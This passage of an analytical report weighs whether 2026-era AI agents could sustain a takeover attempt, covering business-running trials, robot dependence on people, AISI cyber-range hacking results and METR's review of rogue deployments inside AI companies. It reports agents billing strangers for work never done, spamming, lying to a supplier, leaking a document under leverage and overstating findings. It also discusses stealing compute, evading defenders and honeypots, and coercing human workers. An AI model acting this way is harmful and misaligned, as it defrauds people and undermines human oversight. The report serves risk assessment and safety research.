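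$$698 \times \frac{4}{1.7} \approx 1{,}642$$

dollars, leaving a loss of only about $70 across all five. This assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fill, and it leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon did not publish. Even so, Fable doesn't seem to have been hopelessly far from breaking even. Andon likewise concludes that models are getting close to running a profitable business, though it also offers a platform for companies run by AI and so has an interest in that conclusion.

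These trials were very short. Many competent people would fail to make a profit from a new business in three or four days, especially if they couldn't contact potential customers. The tests are better evidence that agents can't make money quickly on demand than that they could never support themselves.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) suggests that breaking rules doesn't help an agent much if it does so badly. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and their total revenue was $0. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

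### What went wrong

**AI agents lose track of facts.** Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Models in Vending-Bench misremember prices so often that Andon counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or clearly made one up. Tools can fix much of this. When Andon told Luna to search its memory, it found the policy and recommended dismissing the worker. But an agent working alone would need to check its records without a reminder, and it would have no obvious reason to search for a rule it had forgotten existed.

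People can talk AI agents into bad deals, as they did to get the discounts in Project Vend and the giveaway in the newsroom. Newer models still have this weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic attributed partly to weakness against adversarial agents. Defenders facing a takeover attempt would have a much stronger motive to exploit this than people who wanted free snacks, and might trick the agents into revealing where they were running.

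Models can also persuade others. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when the price was $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price. This is some evidence that a model can gain from bargaining dishonestly, although the supplier was simulated. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score without lying, so Andon's results aren't evidence that an agent has to deceive people to do well.

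**Failing to notice a mistake.** Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. With the toilet seat covers, Luna may have forgotten what they were for, or it may have realised that it had ordered far too many and tried to sell the rest, which would be a weak form of error recovery. Astra never seems to have realised that its reading of the delivery rule was losing it sales, perhaps because customers who are turned away usually leave without complaining.

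**Lacking a workable strategy.** Axel Backlund, Andon's other co-founder, said early on that Luna could do each task of running a shop, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but that something more strategic might be missing. The $0 in METR's challenge fits this explanation. So does the stock in Andon Market, since nothing in Luna's work shows a clear idea of who would want to shop there. Better memory wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent with perfect records of its candle sales would still have to work out what to sell instead.

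Agents lost some income because they refused to be dishonest, not because they lacked ability. When a sign-up form asked for a date of birth, Fable refused to give a false one, while Gemini twice invented one. Agents trying to take power might not hesitate to lie, so tests of honest business could understate what they could earn. But the false invoices show that willingness to cheat isn't enough to make money.

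### Does an agent need to earn money?

Poor business sense would block a takeover only if every workable plan needed an honest income. That seems unlikely, because agents mainly need computing power, and they can get it without selling anything.

On the routing-around view, theft suits the strengths of present models much better than shopkeeping. Models do best at tasks whose results can be checked, and finding a security hole is one of these. METR's findings suggest that agents inside a company might not need to break in, since they could use computers that their human user already has permission to use. Identity checks make it harder for a model to open accounts, but a person it hired or deceived could pass them, much as the TaskRabbit worker solved the puzzle for GPT-4.

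However, theft may make it harder for an agent to stay unnoticed. A provider has little reason to investigate a paying customer, but the owner of a stolen server may see the bill. To spend stolen money, the agent may also have to pass more identity checks or trust more people. The agents in Bottleneck's test drew complaints and blocks within three days. Those agents were careless, and agents skilled at hacking would probably be harder to catch, but even skilled agents would need to guess what investigators would look for. METR found that models were weak at that kind of judgment.

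The amount of computing power a plan needs also matters. Bottleneck's seven agents cost about $2,800 in model fees over three days, or roughly $130 a day each. At that rate, a thousand agents would cost about $4 million a month. Agents running their own copies would avoid the developer's profit margin but would still need many machines. A small unnoticed theft might pay for a handful of copies, as might the income from a modest business before long, but a large operation would be much harder to hide.

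The failed shops show that current agents are bad at one way of getting resources, but I don't think they show that a takeover attempt would run out of them. Theft could replace the income from a shop, but the agents would have to stay hidden for as long as they needed what they had stolen, so they would be much safer if they needed it for a weekend than for a year.

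## Robots, factories and the need for human hands

Agents can steal computing power, but they can't replace a burnt-out power supply or mend a leaking cooling pipe. People do that work, run the power stations and make the chips. Robots are still far from taking over these jobs. This weakness would make an early takeover attempt fail only if the attempt needed physical work that people refused to do.

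### Passing the butter

Advanced robots often divide the work between two AI models. A language model decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model turns each decision into movements, using camera images to guide the arms and fingers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model's part alone. It comes from Andon Labs, which also ran the vending machine and shop experiments. The test used a small wheeled robot with no arms, so the language model only had to read a map, look at photographs, drive and message people.

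The job was to bring someone butter. The researchers split it into five tasks, added the whole job as a sixth, and had each model try each task five times. Three people also steered the robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
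| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each model's average comes from only 30 runs, so Gemini's lead over Claude amounts to one success. The gap between the models and the people is far too big to be luck.

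Models were worst at noticing what people were doing. In one task, the customer had left the spot marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Six models failed all 30 attempts between them. In another task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later. Models also planned routes in straight lines through walls. The researchers attributed Claude's 60% score on the route task to luck, because its failed attempts happened to nudge the robot round a corner.

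Extra training for robotics didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, Google's model for reasoning about physical tasks, averaged 27%, below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its speed suggests that Google built it from a smaller Gemini model, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the training.

All of these models are more than a year old, and GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 might do much better. Butter-Bench also doesn't test robot hands, which Sharrock and colleagues thought were limiting robots more than reasoning was. They noted that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, was using a fairly small language model, which suggested that folding clothes and emptying dishwashers didn't yet require a more intelligent one.

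### Robots in unfamiliar places

In September 2026, Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The Chinese technology report *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) puts the count at 237 out of 420.

The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person stepped in even once for safety, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains. But the robots had already practised these three chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether a skill carries over to new rooms and objects, not whether a robot could learn a new chore on arrival. Figure also ran the test itself.

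Other robots have begun to do tasks they never practised. Earlier models could rarely combine old skills to do something new, according to Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) in *π0.7*. The model π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence described in April 2026, could load a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which nobody had collected folding data. It succeeded at this 80% of the time, about as often as experienced human operators on their first try with the same robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

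A robot's success can depend heavily on how people explain the task. An early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, but half an hour spent improving the instructions raised this to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. The robot's model still couldn't make toast from a single command. Language models are good at writing instructions, so a frontier model might be able to do some of the work of improving them.

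Keeping a data center running would involve harder work than folding towels. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks, including connecting the cables inside a desktop computer. No robot had attempted the full task. In an easier setting, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds over each. Furniture assembly was at an even earlier stage, since a person still had to drive the screws. Robots were more than 99% reliable at picking items in warehouses because the owner can design the building around the robot.

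### How long robots run without help

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time still needs a person nearby to handle the other 1%. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a robot model of the same name, therefore measures the average time between human interventions while the robot works continuously. Most tests instead let a person reset the scene before each attempt. Few developers publish the time between interventions.

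Figure has an impressive result on a very repetitive job. In May 2026 it livestreamed three humanoids sorting packages. The blog Live in the Future reports that they handled 250,000 packages in about 200 hours without any human intervention. Even that leaves room for frequent breakdowns in a large fleet. If interventions come at random with an average gap of 67 hours, the chance of a clear 200-hour run is

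$$e^{-200/67} \approx 0.05,$$

so the run rules out gaps much shorter than that but not much longer ones. With a gap of 67 hours, 10,000 such operations would need a person about 150 times an hour.

Robots need more help with messier work. At Sea Breeze Cleaners, a robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked on its own 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), so it needed help for nearly five minutes of every hour. Nomagic, which supplies warehouse robots, says a new model roughly halved how often its robots got stuck and called for a person, according to Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026).

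About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, but most of them repeat a fixed routine. An agent that hacked into a car factory might gain control of many arms that can weld one particular joint. Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives a still higher Chinese industry figure. Shipments don't show how many robots do useful work. In one of the better-documented pilots, at a BMW plant, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours, behind extra safety barriers.

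### Why physical skill lags

Language models learned from the internet, but there was no comparable store of data for teaching robots to move. Companies are now trying to make one. Koetsier (2026) says in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. 腾讯科技 reports that this brings in about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by filming around the clock.

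The recordings seem to help a lot. In Figure's test of 30 homes, the same robot with the same practice on the three chores succeeded only 9% of the time if its model hadn't first learned from the recordings. General knowledge from text and pictures is a poor substitute. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots attempted household tasks such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, and succeeded 52% of the time on average. When the company started from an ordinary vision-language model with no robot training, the robots failed at every task.

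Trial and error is also slower with a robot. A coding agent can run hundreds of tests at once and discard the failures, but a robot learning to make a bed needs somebody to unmake it after each successful attempt. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people. Simulations help robots learn to move around, where being 10 centimetres off rarely matters. They help less with grasping a glass, which depends on contact forces that are hard to simulate.

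Mistakes can also break hardware, and a model can't undo that damage the way a coding agent can restore a deleted file from a backup. During the Butter-Bench work, a model tried to warn the researchers about some stairs by driving the robot closer to photograph them, and drove it off the edge.

Researchers disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 debate, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the brains are the bigger problem. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, points to the human hand, with its many touch sensors, and to the cost of repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be useless in most jobs, however clever it was. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% without new hardware supports Cotra's view, at least for simple chores, but doesn't address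 Lee's point about durability.

### The argument from dependence

The weak-link view is most persuasive here. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. People do much of the work of supplying all three, so an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To keep the systems powered, its robots would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. For the population to grow for long, they would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. Cotra argues that AI systems would need to become self-sufficient before wiping people out, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us."

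Skilled hands may not be enough either. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could rediscover the rest by experiment. That may well happen, but the systems of 2026 would have to operate without this knowledge.

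This is a strong argument against present models surviving human extinction. It works only if the AI understands the problem and cares about surviving, since a reckless system could still do enormous damage before it stopped running. It is also much weaker against a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working.

### Getting people to do the work

Human rulers depend on other people for physical work they can't do themselves, such as running power stations, and their power comes from being able to get people to do it. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems might keep firm control of the world while depending on people for key physical tasks, or might manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems need to become self-sufficient.

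AI systems have already used human labor on a small scale. GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent that ran Andon's San Francisco shop commissioned a mural and recruited staff. Those people weren't helping with a takeover, but an AI system that can pay people doesn't need a robot for jobs like painting a wall.

For more complicated work, an AI could direct people who wore cameras and earpieces. In the debate, Lee accepts that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at reasonable cost, but hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. Lee also thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because much of the work is scattered. For example, if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when a machine jams.

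Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. An AI wouldn't have to recruit all of them, though, because it would get most of its physical labor anyway as long as ordinary life continued. Workers at a power station, for example, keep it going because they earn a wage and their neighbors need electricity, and some of that electricity reaches data centers whether or not the workers approve of what happens there.

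If people decide to cut the AI off, they don't have to shut down the economy. They can disconnect particular buildings, stop delivering spare parts or refuse to make repairs. The AI would then need real cooperation from the people in those places, or a credible threat against them. Money and deception might win over a few technicians, but would probably work less well on a public that knew what it was dealing with.

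Butter-Bench tested whether a robot's dependence on people could be used as leverage. The researchers let the robot's battery run low, led the model controlling it to believe the charger was broken, and offered a repair in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph of a laptop showing a confidential document, though it may not have understood what was on the screen. This is very weak evidence that a model would give in under pressure, but it illustrates how people could bargain with a system that needs them for repairs.

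Directing people also takes skills that models lacked in the same tests. An AI that fails to notice that a customer has left the room would struggle to supervise a repair crew. Newer models may be much better at this, and a crew can report in words, which language models handle better than a camera feed.

### Where physical skill matters

Physical skill hardly matters for agents trying to start running without permission, because they need credentials and computers they can reach over a network. It also does little to help them stay unnoticed, since a robot entering a server room would attract more attention than the use of a stolen password.

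The agents can rent or steal computing power that people have already installed, but if they want more than that, they need builders and electricians to build new data centers. They could hire these workers through a front company. The workers wouldn't need to know who the client was, but a project that large also involves banks, planners and utilities, any of which might ask.

The agents' lack of hands is a disadvantage when people respond to a takeover attempt. A technician can unplug a server, and present models have no reliable physical way to stop this. They can keep copies in many places, so that defenders have to find and unplug all of them. This helps against a few searches but gives little protection if governments and cloud companies work together and are willing to switch off many machines.

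Physical skill matters most for holding control. An AI could leave physical work to people if they cooperated, but otherwise it would need enough robots to keep its chips running, and the robots of 2026 couldn't do that. Physical weakness would therefore be enough to stop any early attempt that had to do without human cooperation. Other attempts would be limited by the AI's ability to keep millions of people working for it, or to hide from them that they were.

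### When the dependence might end

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Cotra assumed that AI companies and their suppliers would automate as fast as they could, so that regulation and other obstacles would add no more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. In June, Cotra added that the forecast also depends on physical work and software being automated in parallel, and on AI becoming much more intelligent overall.

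In the same debate, Lee gave a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Even after a humanoid robot matched a person's abilities, Lee would expect another 10 to 20 years to pass before there were 100 million to a billion affordable ones. Sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier, but they still haven't done so.

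How soon the world has 100 million humanoids depends heavily on how fast production grows. Suppose companies make 50,000 in 2026. If production doubles every year, the total reaches 100 million around the end of 2036. If it quadruples every year, roughly the growth one research firm reported for early 2026, the total gets there during 2032. These dates assume that the robots don't wear out, that factories can sustain such growth for years and that the robots can do the work. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since no present humanoid comes close to replacing an electrician.

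Both sides named developments that would change their minds. Cotra would push the date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which looks unlikely for now given the results from Figure and Physical Intelligence. Lee would move it earlier if the number of humanoids rose sharply, even if their hands were mediocre. Shipments are rising quickly, but Lee considers the robots' durability and repair costs just as important, and there is still little public evidence on either.

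An AI could also become much harder to cut off well before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand people, a small number of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to find out how quickly the number of people needed is falling. Cotra also thinks very advanced systems might skip humanoids by designing tiny self-replicating machines and directing people to do the first laboratory work. The robot tests provide no evidence about how likely that is.

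Companies are already building robots and automating factories for profit, so AI agents that could stay hidden for ten years might not have to automate physical work themselves. A takeover attempt by 2026 models that had to succeed within months would need people to do that work.

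## Breaking into simulated company networks

Breaking into a computer network requires no physical work, and finding security holes is one of the things present models do best. But taking over a whole company network takes dozens of steps in a row, and models are weak at long unsupervised work. The UK's AISI tests this ability on simulated networks. In early 2026, the best models stalled partway through an easy network. By November, two models got through a hard one every time.

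### How the tests work

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. Each one imitates the computers, accounts and internal services of a made-up organisation. AISI gives an agent a goal and some access to the network, then leaves it to work alone.

AISI also sets short puzzles that each test one hacking skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Ranges are harder because the agent has to link many skills across many machines. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, says in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or fix their own errors.

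An attack on The Last Ones, the easier of the two company networks, takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the steps would take a person 20 hours. It deliberately left a weak route through the network, so it can score a run by how many steps the agent completes, even if the agent stalls partway.

The harder network, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so there is no fixed list of steps to count. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether models could find and use a way in that nobody had put there. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agent succeeds if it gains administrator control over the part of the network that belongs to the simulated company's researchers.

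### From stalling partway to finishing every run

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones and never finished. No older model that AISI tried, going back to OpenAI's GPT-4o, finished either. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 and typically got more than halfway.

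Part of the improvement over the oldest models came from a bigger budget. AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 10 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, but let Mythos Preview use 100 million. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones six times in ten, up from three for the earlier version. With so few runs, the rise could be luck. The newer version also finished a range called Cooling Tower, which includes the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than the industrial ones.

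| Network | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated equipment fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the range and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

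*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The five hours in Constantin's headline refers to the newer model's fastest run.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. All 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence about how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get through a different one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on complete attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware,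 it solved 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

Developers may get these improvements without training models specifically for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

### Why a long chain stopped being an obstacle

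Most steps in a break-in quickly give a fairly clear result. For example, an agent can tell right away if a password is rejected or a program crashes. It can then try something else before the failure harms the rest of the plan.

Suppose that each of 32 steps works 70% of the time. An agent that gets only one try at each step completes the chain with probability

$$0.7^{32} \approx 0.000011,$$

or about once in 90,000 runs. Now let the agent see each failure immediately and try again as often as it likes. It will always finish in the end, after an average of about 46 tries. The chain still has 32 steps, but a longer chain now costs the agent time and money instead of making it fail.

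These numbers are invented, and they assume that each new attempt has a fresh chance of working. That assumption can fail, because feedback helps only an agent that can think of something better to try next. GPT-5.6 Sol got the same feedback on Zero Energy as the other two models and failed every time, though AISI notes that more time or different instructions might have helped.

The two Astra models could do this. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It resembles error recovery, which was a frequent weakness in the shop experiments, and suggests that agents recover much better when evidence of an error is clear and arrives quickly.

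The length of the work doesn't explain why agents succeed at hacking and fail at business. In METR's money-making challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and earned nothing. GPT-6 Astra typically worked on the Zero Energy network for nearly two days and always succeeded. The models and tasks differ in other ways too, but an agent with no customers has little evidence of whether the product, the price or the advertisement is at fault, while the agent on the network could usually run another experiment.

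### Safeguards, defenders and a head start

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies when it releases them. Those safeguards make a big difference to human criminals. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to get around the restrictions on hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the AI itself is behind the attack, training it to refuse might make it less likely to attempt a break-in, and monitoring might catch it, but neither would necessarily make it less skilled. Testing without safeguards is therefore the right way to find out whether a lack of skill would defeat a takeover attempt, though it doesn't measure how likely an attempt is.

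The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. An agent could fail any number of times without anyone shutting it out.

To see how much this could matter, return to the imaginary chain of 32 steps. Let $p$ be the chance that a try succeeds, and let $d$ be the chance that a failed try alerts a defender, who ends the attack. The agent gets through the whole chain with probability

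$$\left(\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}\right)^{32}.$$

The table compares a clumsy agent, which succeeds on 70% of its tries, with a careful one, which succeeds on 95%.

| Chance that a failed try raises the alarm | Clumsy agent finishes | Careful agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no defenders) | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 92% |
| 20% | 7% | 72% |

Both agents get a perfect score when nobody is watching, so we can't tell from AISI's 12 out of 12 whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more like the clumsy agent or the careful one. In real networks, unlike in this model, defenders miss many failed attempts and sometimes notice successful ones. Even so, the trial and error that gets an agent through a long chain also gives defenders more chances to notice it.

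RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with defenders, and AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. Irregular's 22 short tasks already include some on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But evading detection in one short task is much easier than staying hidden throughout a long operation.

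Because of a setup error, the models could also reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they had no login details, but that AISI considers them to have effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got a foothold. The perfect scores are therefore much stronger evidence about the models' ability to move through a network than about their ability to get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

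Agents already working inside a company wouldn't need to break in, and they start with more access than the models had in the test. An outside agent might be able to use an opening another attacker had made. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress of a different model that had attacked the same system earlier.

Zero Energy was unusual in other ways, not all of which made the test easier. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer possible ways in.

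These conditions complicate OpenAI's rating of both Astra models' hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. Zero Energy was well built, but it had no defenders, so it was only partly hardened.

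Agents that needed computing power might not have to attack a hardened target. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on real organisations since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Humans were behind these attacks, but agents acting for themselves could also pick organisations that neglect basic security. They would have less choice of target if they needed something held in only one place, such as the weights of an unreleased model.

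### People and Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign

A real spying campaign shows what people could add when models were less reliable. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting through data.

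People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person took five to 20 minutes to approve which data to take.

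The people also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Human judgment compensated for this gap, and a few minutes of it at a time seems to have been enough for at least some of the intrusions to succeed.

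Claude may not have needed people for the other decisions. Spies have their own reasons to choose targets and approve risky steps themselves, even if their tools could make sensible choices. Anthropic's account doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had carried on without approval.

The 80–90% figure is also uncertain, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts were sceptical of it. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have missed any planning that people did elsewhere. A count of activity also gives little weight to a two-minute decision that determines the next four hours of work.

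An agent can test a password in seconds, so a better agent could correct a false finding about one without human help. Checking whether a stolen document is important is much harder, because that depends on what the spies want and already know. The Astra models' habit of running experiments addresses the password problem. Zero Energy didn't test whether models can judge a document's importance, since AISI had already told them what to aim for.

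Anthropic also eventually detected the group's campaign because of Claude's sustained activity, which included thousands of requests, at times several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them. Agents would risk the same detection and bans if they relied on a developer's servers, but they could avoid this by running their own copies of a model.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

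Agents that took over a network would usually need to keep using it, and AISI's tests don't measure whether they could. A run on Zero Energy ended when the model gained control, but in a takeover attempt, agents might need the network's computers for weeks while the owners installed updates, changed passwords and investigated odd behavior. The tests also don't measure how much damage the models could do on a working network, or how much they could help a human attacker.

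AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or larger budgets could produce stronger results, and the models are improving quickly. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the time horizon on hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But stronger results on an undefended network wouldn't settle how well the models would do against active defenders. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face offers some evidence on that question from outside a simulation.

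Defenders can also interfere with the feedback that makes long chains of steps manageable. Security teams sometimes plant fake accounts that no honest employee would use. An agent that logs in to one sees the step succeed, but the login reveals its presence. If the defenders then watch quietly, the agent may keep getting encouraging results for hours. To catch the deception, it would have to suspect that things were going too well, and nothing in Zero Energy required a model to do that.

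## METR's assessment of rogue deployments inside AI companies

Agents that work inside an AI company already have accounts and passwords, are expected to run programs, and are close to a great deal of computing power. But unlike the models on AISI's simulated network, they work under monitoring systems that can alert a person when something looks wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct study so far of whether agents could exploit that position to start a rogue deployment, and how hard it would be for the company to remove.

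### How METR carried out the assessment

For the assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. Outsiders rarely get to test internal models, and a company may use a powerful model internally without ever selling it.

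METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). The evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also considered what hadn't happened, such as feats nobody had reported despite the wide use of capable agents.

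METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious Claude to see what the company's monitoring software would miss. No other company hosted such an exercise for the report, so the most detailed evidence about safeguards comes from Anthropic alone. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable, since it was the first company to let an outsider look.

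METR acknowledges the arrangement's limits. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relations with the companies, and it admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, unlike in some earlier evaluations.

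METR saw the redacted evidence, but readers can't, so they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish enough for outside scientists to form their own views without relying on the evaluators' judgment calls. The pilot only partly meets that standard.

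### Rebuilding whole programs

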